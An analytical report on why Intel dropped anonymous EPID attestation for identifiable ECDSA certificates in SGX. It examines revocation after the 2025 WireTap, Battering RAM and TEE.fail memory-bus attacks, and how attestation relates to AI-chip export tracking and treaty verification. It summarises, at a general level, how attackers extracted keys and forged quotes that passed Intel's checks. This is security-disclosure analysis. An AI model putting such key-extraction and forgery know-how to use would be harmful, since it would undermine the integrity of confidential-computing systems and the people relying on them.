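Intel wrote these rules for its ECDSA certificate service, so they do not show how IAS would have rated an old PC. But the reasoning applies to either kind of signature, because a manufacturer that no longer looks for flaws in a processor has no basis for declaring it safe.

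Intel publishes the dates, so readers can check the closure notice against them. The table shows when regular servicing ends for the main families that could use EPID.

| Processors | Regular servicing ends | Position when IAS closed on 2 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 6th-generation Core (Skylake) | September 2022 | Ended two and a half years earlier |
| 7th-generation Core (Kaby Lake) | March to December 2024 | Ended within the previous 13 months |
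| 8th-generation Core desktops (Coffee Lake) | June 2025 | Three months left |
| Xeon E-2100 and E-2200 servers | June 2025 or June 2026, depending on the model | Three to 15 months left |
| Most 9th-generation Core (Coffee Lake) | June 2026 | 15 months left |
| 10th-generation Core laptops (Ice Lake) | December 2026 | 21 months left |
| 10th-generation Core (Comet Lake) | June 2027 | 27 months left |

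Intel was right that "many" products were past their end-of-servicing dates, but several generations were not. Its first announcement of the closure more accurately described the products as past those dates or approaching them. Intel could have kept IAS open until mid-2027 without attesting any Comet Lake machine that it had stopped servicing. Ageing hardware explains why IAS had to close eventually, but it didn't force Intel to choose April 2025.

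Moving to ECDSA helped the owners of older PCs only briefly. Someone with an 8th-generation desktop who switched to ECDSA on the day IAS closed had less than three months of servicing left. The next TCB recovery after that would end the machine's up-to-date status under ECDSA too.

### What the departure of PCs cannot explain

This explanation fits the timing of IAS's closure much better than the timing of Intel's earlier decisions. Intel introduced ECDSA attestation in December 2018, before it released its 10th-generation PC chips with SGX. When it launched Ice Lake servers without EPID in April 2021, it was still servicing every generation of Core processor that had SGX, and IAS would run for another four years. A shortage of working EPID machines therefore cannot have been the reason for either decision.

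A server chip could support both systems. According to Intel, customers could attest Xeon E-2200 and E-2300 processors through either IAS or DCAP. When Intel explained in 2022 why its large servers lacked EPID, it did not mention PCs.

PCs may still have influenced the decision indirectly. The 11th-generation laptops appeared some months before the Ice Lake servers, so Intel presumably knew while it was preparing those servers that SGX was leaving PCs. Bringing EPID to the large Xeon line would have meant maintaining an anonymous system on new hardware after Intel had begun dropping SGX from the PCs whose users EPID was meant to protect. This is a plausible reason to leave EPID off the servers, but Intel has not published anything that shows it reasoned this way.

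In the closure notice, Intel also presents the results of its own decisions as background. Newer products supported only ECDSA because Intel had built them that way, and no new PCs needed IAS because Intel had removed SGX from them. PC owners lost anonymous attestation when they bought new computers, without choosing to give it up. The third explanation therefore accounts for how anonymous attestation lost its users, but not for why Intel stopped serving them.

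### Who was left, and who objected

The remaining publicly known users were mostly running servers. Secret Network, the blockchain from which researchers had extracted the master secret in 2022, moved from EPID to DCAP in a May 2024 upgrade. In its announcement, Secret Network told node operators that Intel's plans made the move necessary and promised faster processors and lower costs. It did not mention that their machines would become identifiable.

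Some operators soon had to replace their hardware anyway. In late 2025, Secret Network's developers announced in *Upcoming Network Upgrades* that they would block Xeon E-2200 and older processors that December because Intel had ended or was ending their servicing. The E-2200 can use ECDSA attestation, so the problem was its age rather than its signature. The developers asked operators to send in the machine IDs of their replacements so that the network would accept them. In the only reply to the post, someone asked why the developers had not identified and banned other old machines too.

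Phala had a larger group of SGX users. In September 2025, it counted nearly 29,000 active miners, who supply SGX machines to its older network. It proposed shutting that network down, partly because Intel was now concentrating on TDX and on confidential computing with graphics processors. The proposal does not mention anonymity. A commenter objected to Phala's approach on security grounds, arguing that ordinary users should not host enclaves because they have physical access to the machines. If networks take that advice, they will exclude the operators whose machines identify a person.

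Intel is also phasing out the remaining SGX software for PCs, as it did the hardware. It expects to stop updating the Windows versions by the end of 2026, while the Linux versions continue.

There was no visible campaign to save anonymous attestation. Intel's forum announcement of the closure drew no replies. Armin, the IAS customer who knew that ECDSA meant weaker privacy, asked for technical help, and nobody in these discussions argued that Intel should keep EPID for the sake of privacy.

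This silence is weak evidence that people did not value anonymity. IAS dealt with software companies, so a person watching a film on a PC had no account with Intel and probably did not know that EPID hid which PC had requested the decryption keys. Companies that cared could have complained to Intel privately. By 2025, many of the people EPID had protected owned newer PCs without SGX or had lost the programs that used it, so they had no reason to object.

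## Whether platform certificates made revocation work better

If anonymity made stolen SGX keys hard to revoke, Intel should have found revocation much easier once every quote could be traced to one machine's certificate. In autumn 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from servers that used ECDSA attestation. One team also ran a public bot that signed false quotes with a genuine key, which Intel had to revoke.

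### Three cheap attacks on servers

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called WireTap on 30 September 2025. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published another, Battering RAM, at about the same time. The WireTap researchers then extended their work to servers with newer memory and disclosed that attack, TEE.fail, on 28 October. All three attacks require physical access, because the attacker has to attach a small device to the server's memory.

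| Attack | Intel servers affected | Credential obtained | Cost of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 3rd-generation Xeon | SGX attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | 3rd-generation Xeon | Platform provisioning key | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 | Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) | Under $1,000 |

The prices come from SecurityWeek for WireTap, from KU Leuven for Battering RAM, and from the TEE.fail team itself. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in their poster, *TEE.fail*, that an earlier study put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the TEE.fail attacker must also take over the operating system, but someone who owns the server can do that. The time needed is three minutes according to Schneier's post and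 about 15 according to the developer at Ritual.

Brickell and Li had expected few revocations because physical attacks do not scale. An attacker still needs access to each machine, but can now reuse an inexpensive device and finish in minutes.

An attacker with the stolen keys can falsify almost anything a quote covers. With a PCK, the attacker can certify attestation keys that no Intel quoting enclave created, and use them to sign any SGX or TDX report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged TDX quote with nonsensical program fingerprints that still got Intel's highest rating, "UpToDate". Chuang and colleagues also ran GPU workloads with no protection, and passed the checks by combining a forged TDX quote with a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer.

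Intel cannot repair the affected processors, because a microcode update cannot change how they encrypt memory. Intel (2025) also said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it would not assign them a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. It took the same position on TEE.fail. TCB recovery, which limited the damage from software attacks under EPID, is little help here because a thief who keeps the server can install every update and still extract the new key. The remaining option is to revoke individual machines, which is what Brickell and Li designed EPID's revocation lists to do.

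The PC version of SGX was better protected against these attacks. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that its memory encryption produced a different result on every write, and that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues attribute the weaker encryption on servers to Intel's effort to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel's move to large servers thus made keys easier to steal physically at about the same time as they became identifiable.

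### The bot and the revocation list

Intel published a security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), on 28 October, the day the researchers disclosed the attack. In a later notice on its support forum, Intel described the researchers' bot and said it had updated its certificate revocation lists (CRLs) to limit the effect of the bot's quotes. It told verifiers to make sure their list was dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. A verifier with that list should reject the bot's quotes.

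Intel therefore published an effective list 12 days after the public disclosure. The true delay may have been longer or shorter, because the researchers had reported the attack to Intel before the announcement, and Intel did not say when it learned which key the bot was using. Twelve days is far less than the seven months Intel had planned for recovery from ÆPIC Leak, but that recovery required waiting for owners to update a whole class of processors, while stopping the bot required only a new list.

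Identification made this simple because a standard ECDSA quote carries the PCK certificate. Intel could have read the serial number from any one of the bot's quotes, and honest servers didn't have to do anything. But the bot was also about the easiest case for a revocation system, because its makers had told Intel about the attack and were issuing forgeries in public. Under EPID, they could have given Intel the key, and one entry on the private-key list would have stopped the bot. If they had refused, Intel could have obtained a quote from the bot and added that quote's signature to the signature revocation list.

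The new CRL did not reach everyone. The researchers distributed the bot with a sample verification tool whose zip file contained a saved copy of the old CRL. Intel warned that the bot's quotes would continue to pass in that tool. The old list did not include the revoked certificate, and every signature in the chain was still valid.

A real customer can end up in the same position. According to Intel's *API Specification for PCCS*, the caching service in data centres also supplies the PCK certificate revocation list (CRL), so a customer may get an old copy. A lenient customer could keep using that copy after it expires. A customer who accepts a list supplied with the quote is at greater risk, because a forger would supply the newest list that omits the stolen key.

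Customers can guard against outdated CRLs by setting a minimum CRL number and refusing any list with a lower number. This works because Intel numbers every CRL, and under the X.509 standard each new list has a higher number than the last. Fortanix recommends a similar check for Intel's data on security levels. The customer still needs a reliable source to tell them when the minimum has gone up.

IAS did not have this problem, because if Intel had revoked the bot's key there, every customer would have benefited at once. That advantage came from central verification, not anonymity, so customers who checked EPID signatures themselves would have had stale lists too. Data centres wanted to keep attesting when they could not reach Intel, but a verifier cannot learn of new revocations during that time.

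### Restoring trust in a machine

In its notice to verifiers, Intel asked anyone who suspected misuse of a genuine key to report it to the company's product security team, but did not explain how an owner could make a server trustworthy again after its key had leaked.

In the forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a user named Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supported, how long they took and when verifiers would start rejecting the old key. Elod was worried about second-hand processors, since someone could extract a key months or years before a company installed the machine, then use the key later. Locking the server in a secure room would not help if the key had already been stolen. The question had no replies in late November 2025.

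Intel's large servers have a BIOS option called SGX Factory Reset, which generates new platform keys. The Ritual developer explains that the reset also changes the Platform Instance ID, the identifier in the certificates of multi-processor platforms. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset servers when deploying them, to clear information that someone could use to forge quotes. Anyone who had copied the old key would then hold a key for an identity that the owner no longer uses.

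The reset fixes the owner's own server but does not revoke the old certificate. A customer who accepts any genuine Intel machine would still accept a quote signed with the stolen key until Intel revoked the certificate or its security level fell out of date.

Resets could also help a thief. After Intel revokes a leaked key, the thief could try to reset the server, register it under a new identity and extract another key. Intel's registration service is supposed to prevent this by accepting only what Intel calls a "genuine, non-revoked SGX platform". How well this works depends on whether Intel revokes the processors themselves or only the platform identity, which a reset replaces. If Intel revokes only the identity, the thief could keep extracting new keys from the same server, and identifying each key would do little to stop them.

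### One leaked key under each system

Suppose a thief extracts the key from one server and uses it to persuade the company with the medical records that a program is running in an enclave. The table compares EPID as customers used it, through IAS, with ECDSA quotes that the company checks itself.

| Situation | EPID with IAS | ECDSA with the customer's own verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes the key | Intel adds the key to the private-key list | Intel adds the certificate's serial number to the CRL |
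| Investigators have a forged quote but not the key | Intel lists the signature, and every honest chip in the group must prove that it did not make it | Intel reads the serial number from the certificate and adds it to the CRL |
| The thief poses as many machines to one customer | The customer can tell only if it chose linkable signatures | The customer sees the same PPID each time |
| The thief approaches many customers once each | The customers cannot match their records | The customers can match their records if they share them |
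| What the customer must fetch | The group's signature list, before the server signs | The CRL, before or after the server signs |
| When revocation takes effect | When Intel updates IAS | When each customer obtains the new CRL |
| Nobody notices the forgery | The key works until Intel retires its group | The key works until its security level becomes outdated or its certificate expires |

If someone publishes the key, EPID and platform certificates handle revocation about equally well. Platform certificates are most useful when investigators have only a forged quote, because they avoid the burden that EPID puts on uncompromised chips. If investigators found forgeries from 1,000 stolen keys in one EPID group, the signature list would add at least five seconds to every attestation in the group, at the five milliseconds per entry that van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured. A CRL entry is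 roughly 50 bytes, so revoking 1,000 certificates would add about 50 kilobytes to a file that each verifier downloads once and can use for many quotes.

Verifiers need more memory to check long CRLs, however. On 19 December 2025, 40 days after the date in its notice about the bot, Intel released a new version of its DCAP software. In the release notes, Intel (2025) reported that it had enlarged the quote verification enclave, in which customers can check quotes, to "support long Certificate Revocation List". Intel gave no reason for the change and did not mention TEE.fail. Excluding one bot's machine would hardly have required it, even if Intel had to revoke several certificates, so Intel may have revoked many more machines or may only have been preparing to. Either way, Intel accommodated a long list by giving verifiers more memory, without slowing down honest chips.

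Certificates also stop a thief from using one key to pose as many machines. The thief can generate a new attestation key for each quote and change the QE_ID in the quote's header, but Intel's certificate ties the PCK to one machine. The service that takes a majority answer from nine enclaves could see that all nine quotes came from the same platform if it compared the certificates. Comparing the attestation keys wouldn't reveal this, because they would all be different.

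Identification helps much less when a thief is careful. A single cloud server can legitimately serve many customers, so two customers who find the same PPID in their records have no reason to suspect a stolen key. The quote also does not show where the machine is. The real server could be running normally in a data centre while the thief signs quotes in its name from somewhere else. To notice, a customer would need to know where that server should be and whether the quote came from there. Until somebody notices, Intel has nothing to put on the CRL. Sakurai similarly notes that Intel's revocation depends on someone first reporting the compromise and may then take time.

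A stolen key that nobody has noticed may stop working only when Intel declares its security level out of date. Both systems can do this, but neither does it quickly. In a document on grace periods, Intel partly blames anonymity for the difficulty of acting quickly under EPID. It says that because clients were anonymous, a service provider might have no control over their machines, and marking unpatched machines as out of date immediately could have cut off many users before they had a chance to update. This is the nearest Intel comes to saying that anonymity got in the way of security. But the film service could not have updated its customers' PCs even if it had known every serial number, because other people owned the machines. Intel has also kept a grace period under ECDSA, where standard TCB Info can lag the early version by a year.

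Neither kind of revocation can protect a secret that has already leaked. Chuang and colleagues showed this by obtaining Secret Network's master secret, which researchers had first extracted in 2022. They could have used a stolen PCK to join the network with a forged quote. Instead, they ran a node, read a key from its enclave, and used that key to obtain the master secret without extracting the server's attestation keys. The node's attestation was genuine, so there was no false quote to detect.

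Intel had a security reason to prefer platform certificates, because they let it revoke a machine from a single forged quote with almost no effect on anyone else. But they do not make a stolen key much easier to discover, and Intel could have used EPID to revoke the one key it is publicly known to have revoked after TEE.fail. The events of 2025 therefore make revocation more plausible as a contributing reason for the switch than as the main one.

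### Admitting machines instead of revoking them

Many SGX and TDX users responded to the attacks by deciding in advance which machines to trust. According to the Ritual developer, every blockchain network that published a response either already had controls on who could join or added them. Secret Network lets servers on Microsoft's Azure join without individual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are. Other servers must be on an approved list or be approved by a network vote. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which users send secrets only to particular processors they know are in secure places.

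An admission list can block a stolen key even when nobody knows it was stolen. If a thief buys a server, extracts its key and signs valid quotes with it, those quotes will still be rejected if the server is not on the list. The list doesn't help if someone extracted a server's key before the server was added, which is why Elod's question about second-hand processors matters and why an owner might reset a server before adding it.

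This defence uses identity much more than the CRL does. Intel suggests that owners show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold. It has since designed Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the owner signs a statement about a server's Platform Instance ID and a customer compares that ID with the one in the PCK certificate. The Ritual developer complained that Intel had not yet released the tools for this, but by September 2026 Intel was shipping the endorsements as part of DCAP, according to Sakurai.

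Sakurai's own system, TEE Anchor, does the same job for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. An organisation issues a certificate for each machine it owns and publishes its own CRL, so it can revoke a compromised machine without waiting for the chip maker. In Sakurai's tests, checking the extra certificate added about five milliseconds to an attestation, and checking the owner's CRL added less than one millisecond more. The owner may also be the first to know that a machine has been sold or tampered with. But customers still have to obtain the owner's latest CRL, and a stale copy would cause the same trouble as it did with the bot.

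An attestation report can sometimes show who runs a machine without a signing key unique to that machine. AMD lets registered cloud providers replace a chip's own attestation key with one derived from a secret that AMD holds for that provider. The key's certificate shows that the report came from the provider's fleet. To get the key, the provider must give AMD the chip's identifier, so AMD knows which machine received it, much as Intel knew which machines joined an EPID group.

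## The case that anonymous attestation on AI chips would be dropped again

Intel built EPID into SGX from the start, and for about three years its customers had no alternative. An anonymous scheme for AI chips would not have that advantage. Nvidia, AMD and Intel already sell hardware that attests AI workloads with identifiable keys, so somebody would have to add anonymity to a system that works without it. They would then have to maintain it in data centres, the first market where Intel dropped EPID.

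### What AI servers sign with now

Suppose the company with the medical records wants to run an AI model on them. It rents a server in which an Intel or AMD processor controls several Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). The processor and the GPUs attest separately, and the company checks both attestations before it releases its key.

Starting with the H100, Nvidia has given each data-centre GPU its own signing key and a certificate for that key. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, together with a random number sent by the company checking the GPU, which proves the report is fresh. The company follows the certificates back to Nvidia's root, checks that none has been revoked, and compares the report with Nvidia's reference values. It can do this itself or use a service that Nvidia runs. Like a PCK certificate, the GPU's certificate identifies one device to every customer.

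Intel's processors use PCK certificates for TDX as well as SGX. An AMD processor normally signs with its own key, whose certificate contains the chip's identifier.

| Hardware | Whose certificate the verifier sees | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia data-centre GPU | The GPU's | The GPU |
| Intel server processor with TDX | The platform's | The server |
| AMD server processor with its own key | The chip's | The chip |
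| AMD server processor with a provider's key | The cloud provider's | The provider, and also the chip unless the provider hides its identifier |

AMD's provider keys come closest to anonymous attestation. A provider can have its data-centre processors leave the chip identifier out of their reports, so the customer learns only that a genuine AMD processor in that provider's fleet signed the report. AMD and the provider can still identify the chip. Omitting the identifier achieves little in an AI server, however, because the GPUs in the same machine still present their own certificates. Hiding the machine would require every component that attests to be anonymous.

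### The buyers who had no use for EPID

Data-centre customers left EPID mainly so they could verify quotes without relying on Intel, and hardly any of them publicly defended its anonymity. The cloud providers and large AI companies that buy most data-centre AI chips have as little reason to want anonymity. A rented GPU's identifier, like an SGX server's, usually reveals only which of a known company's machines did the work.

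Anonymous attestation would also take a chip maker more engineering time. The company would need a second kind of key, a way to issue it, revocation lists and software for verifiers, and it could not drop its identifiable system in exchange. Intel ran two systems for about six years and then closed the one with fewer new products.

This argument assumes that the people who check AI chips will be the people who rent them. But a government might want to verify how another country's companies use their chips, and the owners might not want it to learn which chips they have. That could create a demand for anonymity that the market has not. For now that demand is hypothetical, whereas governments already have a practical reason to ask for identifiable chips.

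### Finding a smuggled chip

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions by buying chips through companies in other countries. To enforce the rules, officials need to know whether a particular chip is still with its authorized buyer.

Brickell and Li, who designed EPID, wrote that there is no need to revoke a device's key if the device changes owner or is stolen, because "it is a valid platform". That makes sense for a film service, which only needs to know that a player will protect its decryption keys. But a smuggled GPU with its key and firmware intact is also valid, and an EPID signature from it would correctly show that it was genuine. The problem is where the chip is and who has it, which the signature doesn't show.

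EPID's revocation lists would work poorly against smuggled chips. Officials would not have a smuggled chip's key, so they would need a signature from the chip to revoke it, and a smuggler can avoid producing any signatures that officials would see. Even if officials collected signatures from 900 smuggled chips in one group, every legitimate chip in that group would need about 4.5 extra seconds to sign, at the 5 milliseconds per entry measured for SGX. With device certificates, the maker can look up a missing chip's serial number in its sales records and revoke the certificate before the chip has signed anything.

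Location checks also need to identify the chip. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July draft of the bill, mentions "ping-based location verification" through a trusted "landmark" server. In such a check, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the realistic limit is about 1,000 kilometres.

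The timing of a reply proves only that some genuine chip is nearby. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia imports 1,000 GPUs and secretly sends 900 to China. If the signatures were unlinkable, the 100 that stayed could each answer ten pings, and the server would receive 1,000 valid replies. With device certificates, the server could detect that the same 100 GPUs were answering repeatedly and list the 900 that had not answered.

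EPID's linkable signatures would also expose this trick. If the export authority used one fixed name for all its checks, 100 GPUs could produce only 100 pseudonyms. The exporter could record each GPU's pseudonym before shipping, so the authority could tell which GPUs had gone missing. Verifiers that used other names could not match their records with the authority's. A simpler option is to give every GPU two credentials, an identifiable one for its maker's location checks and an anonymous one for everyone else.

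Export enforcement therefore gives officials a good reason to require that someone can identify each chip, but no reason to require that every verifier can. But it weakens the commercial case for anonymity, because it makes the identifiable credential compulsory and the anonymous one an optional extra.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software

Congress has not yet settled what it will require. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on a senator's website, said the Senate would fold the act into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill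 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress was still negotiating in mid-November and expected to release the final text in December.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee passed would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate a mechanism on exported chips that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking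 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which reports his account, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Even if the bill passes, it may not require chips to sign anything. The 2025 draft would have accepted several alternatives to pings, including a periodic audit at the buyer's site and a certificate from a US-headquartered company stating that it could account for all its chips and had kept continuous control of them. The committee's version still lets the Commerce Department choose among inspections, pings and other methods. With inspections, an inspector can read serial numbers in the server room while the chips' remote attestation stays anonymous.

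Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, so a smuggler could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. If audits proved easy to evade, officials would have more reason to turn to pings, and so to identifiable chips. Pings would also miss some violations. An amendment to the House defence bill that Huizenga (2026) drafted in June 2026 covers chips "illegally diverted or accessed", but a banned customer can use a chip over the internet while it is exactly where it should be, and neither its location nor its identity would reveal this.

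On 30 November 2026, before the law required it, Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool to combat smuggling. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company was also setting up a team for national security and global intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) described the new rule as a requirement to verify where the chips are, and said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions in Congress about export controls.

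Nvidia's rule is a condition it sets for certain customers, and it does not cover neoclouds in the United States. It is still the clearest sign of where oversight of AI chips is heading, because a location report is useful for enforcement only if Nvidia can match it to a chip it sold. The location goes to Nvidia, which already knew the chip's serial number, and nothing in the announcement requires the chip to be identifiable to anyone else.

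### Two anonymous schemes that hardly anyone used

Cryptographers designed DAA, the anonymous attestation scheme from which EPID developed, for the TPM, a security chip in PCs. DAA has fared even worse there than EPID did at Intel.

In *Is DAA (direct anonymous attestion) being used?*, Perlman (July 2016) asked a cryptography mailing list whether anyone used the scheme. She knew of two deployed uses of the TPM, disk encryption with Microsoft's BitLocker and a substitute for smart cards, and neither used DAA. Disk encryption happens on the owner's machine and involves no remote verifier, so there is nobody to hide the chip's identity from.

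The scheme also had technical faults. The second generation of the TPM used an elliptic-curve version called ECDAA. *One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reported that its interfaces had "severe shortcomings". The published security proofs were incorrect, and the interfaces let outside software make the TPM raise chosen elements to the power of its secret key, which weakened its security. The Trusted Computing Group changed how the TPM implemented ECDAA, but soon stopped requiring it. Version 1.05 of the group's specification for PCs, which Dasharo's *Compliance with specification* dates to September 2020, made ECDAA optional. The group's security certification rules did the same a year later, according to the change history in its *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025), which gives no reason.

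Security keys, small devices for logging in to websites, have a similar history. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passwordless logins, designed them to create a separate key pair for every website, so that two websites cannot tell that they have the same visitor. Its *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022) explains that attestation must be equally unlinkable, or it would undo this protection. WebAuthn, the standard that browsers follow for these logins, therefore included ECDAA as one way for security keys to attest.

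Nobody seems to have implemented ECDAA. In August 2018, a security company's blog post raised concerns about the algorithm and advised developers to wait before using it. On 28 April 2020, *Remove ECDAA?* (de Water, 2020) reported finding no support for it in the source code of Chromium or Firefox, and no sign that anyone had dealt with the concerns. Jones (2020) replied the next day that it was "already unusable" because the working group had decided not to register an identifier for it. On 27 May, *Remove mentions of ECDAA* (Langley, 2020) deleted it from the draft standard. The FIDO Alliance still published its own specification of the algorithm two years later.

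These cases differ from EPID's because Intel's customers had no choice but to use EPID, which worked in practice for years. ECDAA was one option among several, and developers chose others. An anonymous scheme for AI chips would be in ECDAA's position, since the chips already have working credentials. The flaws also matter, because a complicated algorithm that few people use gets less testing and gives developers one more reason to avoid it.

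Security keys also provide the best reply to this argument, because their makers dropped ECDAA but kept anonymity. Many of them put the same attestation key in a large batch of devices, so a website learns the model but not the individual device. This method is crude, because one compromised device may force the manufacturer to revoke the certificate for the whole batch. The Janssen Project's *Platform Authenticator Support* describes a neater method, in which Apple's certificate authority issues a new attestation certificate for every login credential. The certificate contains nothing that identifies the device, and the authority does not store the data it receives.

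Nvidia could do the same for GPUs. Its server would check a GPU's permanent certificate and issue short-lived certificates that stated only the model and security level. A data centre could collect a week's supply in advance, so an outage at Nvidia would not stop attestation. Customers could verify these certificates themselves with the software they already use for ordinary signatures, and export officials could still ask Nvidia about a missing chip.

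This gives weaker privacy than EPID. Nvidia would act as the privacy certification authority that DAA was designed to replace, and could link each certificate to a GPU if it kept records. A cloud customer that only wants to hide its GPUs from other customers may trust Nvidia this far, but a government that regards Nvidia as an arm of the United States probably would not.

### The move to quantum-resistant signatures

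A large quantum computer could break both ECDSA and EPID, because both depend on elliptic curves. Chip makers are preparing to replace them, but only ECDSA has a standard replacement.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised two quantum-resistant signature schemes for general use, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of finding certain short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in Blockchain* (2026) reports that ML-DSA signatures take 2,420, 3,309 or 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level. SLH-DSA is based on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for longer than lattices, but its signatures are slow to generate and take 7.8 to 49.8 kilobytes, according to *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026).

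Hardware standards bodies are already adopting ML-DSA. The Trusted Computing Group's December 2025 draft of the *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) requires every new TPM to support ML-DSA at one of the two higher security levels. The draft leaves ECDAA optional and lists no quantum-resistant anonymous scheme.

Researchers have designed such schemes, but the early ones had very large signatures. In 2019, *A Lattice-based Enhanced Privacy ID*, by EL Kassem, Fiolhais and colleagues, presented a working version of EPID built on lattices. On a desktop computer with a fast processor, signing took 361 seconds and verifying took 114, and each signature took up 836 megabytes. Revocation is the slow part of ordinary EPID, but here a revocation list of 1,000 signatures added only 13 seconds to signing. The paper also mentions a hash-based version of EPID by Boneh,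 Eskandarian and Fisch, whose signatures are megabytes in size.

| Scheme | Hides the signer? | Resists quantum computers? | Signature size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, as used in SGX | No | No | 64 bytes |
| EPID on elliptic curves (2010) | Yes | No | 257 bytes |
| ML-DSA | No | Yes | 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes |
| SLH-DSA | No | Yes | 7.8 to 49.8 kilobytes |
| Hash-based EPID (2019) | Yes | Yes | Megabytes |
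| Lattice-based EPID (2019) | Yes | Yes | 836 megabytes |

Anonymity made an elliptic-curve signature about four times as large, whereas the lattice prototype's anonymous signature was roughly 250,000 times as large as a mid-level ML-DSA signature. EL Kassem and colleagues acknowledged the size and said they wanted to encourage research, not to beat the hash-based scheme. Cryptographers have since reduced related lattice constructions, such as group signatures, to roughly 100 kilobytes, although not all of these include EPID's revocation by signature.

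Signature size is a much smaller obstacle in an AI data centre than on a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's draft requires a TPM to hold a data item of at least 8,500 bytes, enough for one large quantum-resistant certificate. An AI server has ample memory and could send a 100-kilobyte signature over an ordinary gigabit connection in about a millisecond. If it attested once an hour, even a few seconds of computation would be negligible.

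The harder problem is that post-quantum anonymous schemes are immature. Chip designers choose hardware features years before the chips reach customers, and they prefer algorithms that a standards body has approved and other companies have tested. A designer choosing today can get ML-DSA from a published standard, but would have to pick an anonymous scheme from research papers. Errors in the security proofs for ECDAA went unnoticed even though it was part of an international standard, so a cautious designer would want others to examine a new scheme for some time before adopting it.

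Nvidia could avoid this difficulty by issuing short-lived certificates, because both these and the chip's permanent certificate could use ML-DSA. The quantum transition is therefore mainly a problem for the kind of anonymity that EPID offered, in which not even the issuer could trace a signature. Chip makers could still offer a weaker kind, which hides a chip's identity from verifiers but not from its maker, using algorithms that NIST has already standardised.

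## The case that anonymous attestation on AI chips could last

Intel's customers complained mostly about IAS, and an AI chip maker could offer anonymous signatures without such a service. EPID was also used much more widely than its end in SGX suggests. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) lists it among the anonymous authentication schemes that industry adopted, and reports that billions of chips carry it and that it is covered by an ISO standard.

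Publishing the group public keys and revocation lists would let customers verify signatures themselves. That would largely address every complaint on Intel's list except the last, which is that some environments do not permit anonymity.

EPID would also suit AI data centres better than it suited PCs, because an always-on server can fetch the newest signature revocation list before it needs to sign, and a data centre has staff to install updates.

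None of this gives anyone a reason to want anonymity. Server customers rarely had a reason to want it, but owners of AI chips might if their rivals would like to know what chips they own.

### What a list of chips gives away

Suppose a cloud company wants to know how many GPUs a competitor has. It rents 1,000 of them for an hour and records their certificates. A month later it rents another 1,000 and finds that 50 have certificates it has already recorded. If the competitor assigns GPUs at random, the first 1,000 were about one in 20 of its GPUs, so it has about 20,000. Repeating this would let the company track the competitor's purchases. If the signatures were unlinkable, the company could not tell which GPUs it had rented before, so it could not make the estimate.

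Rival states that agreed to limit AI development might give away much more. Suppose each state declares its AI data centres, and every chip in them attests daily to a joint inspectorate. If the chips sign with their own certificates, the inspectorate builds a register of each state's chips. New certificates reveal purchases, and a certificate that turns up at a different site reveals a transfer. If 400 chips stop attesting, they may have broken down, or the state may have moved them to a secret military site.

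*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. A state may then believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less secure. The paper calls this tradeoff the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines.

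However, states may mind revealing their chips less than this suggests. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider ownership of AI chips less sensitive than their use. A competitor that obtained a model's weights could profit from them directly, but could do much less with a list of data centres. An enemy might use the list to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the same danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

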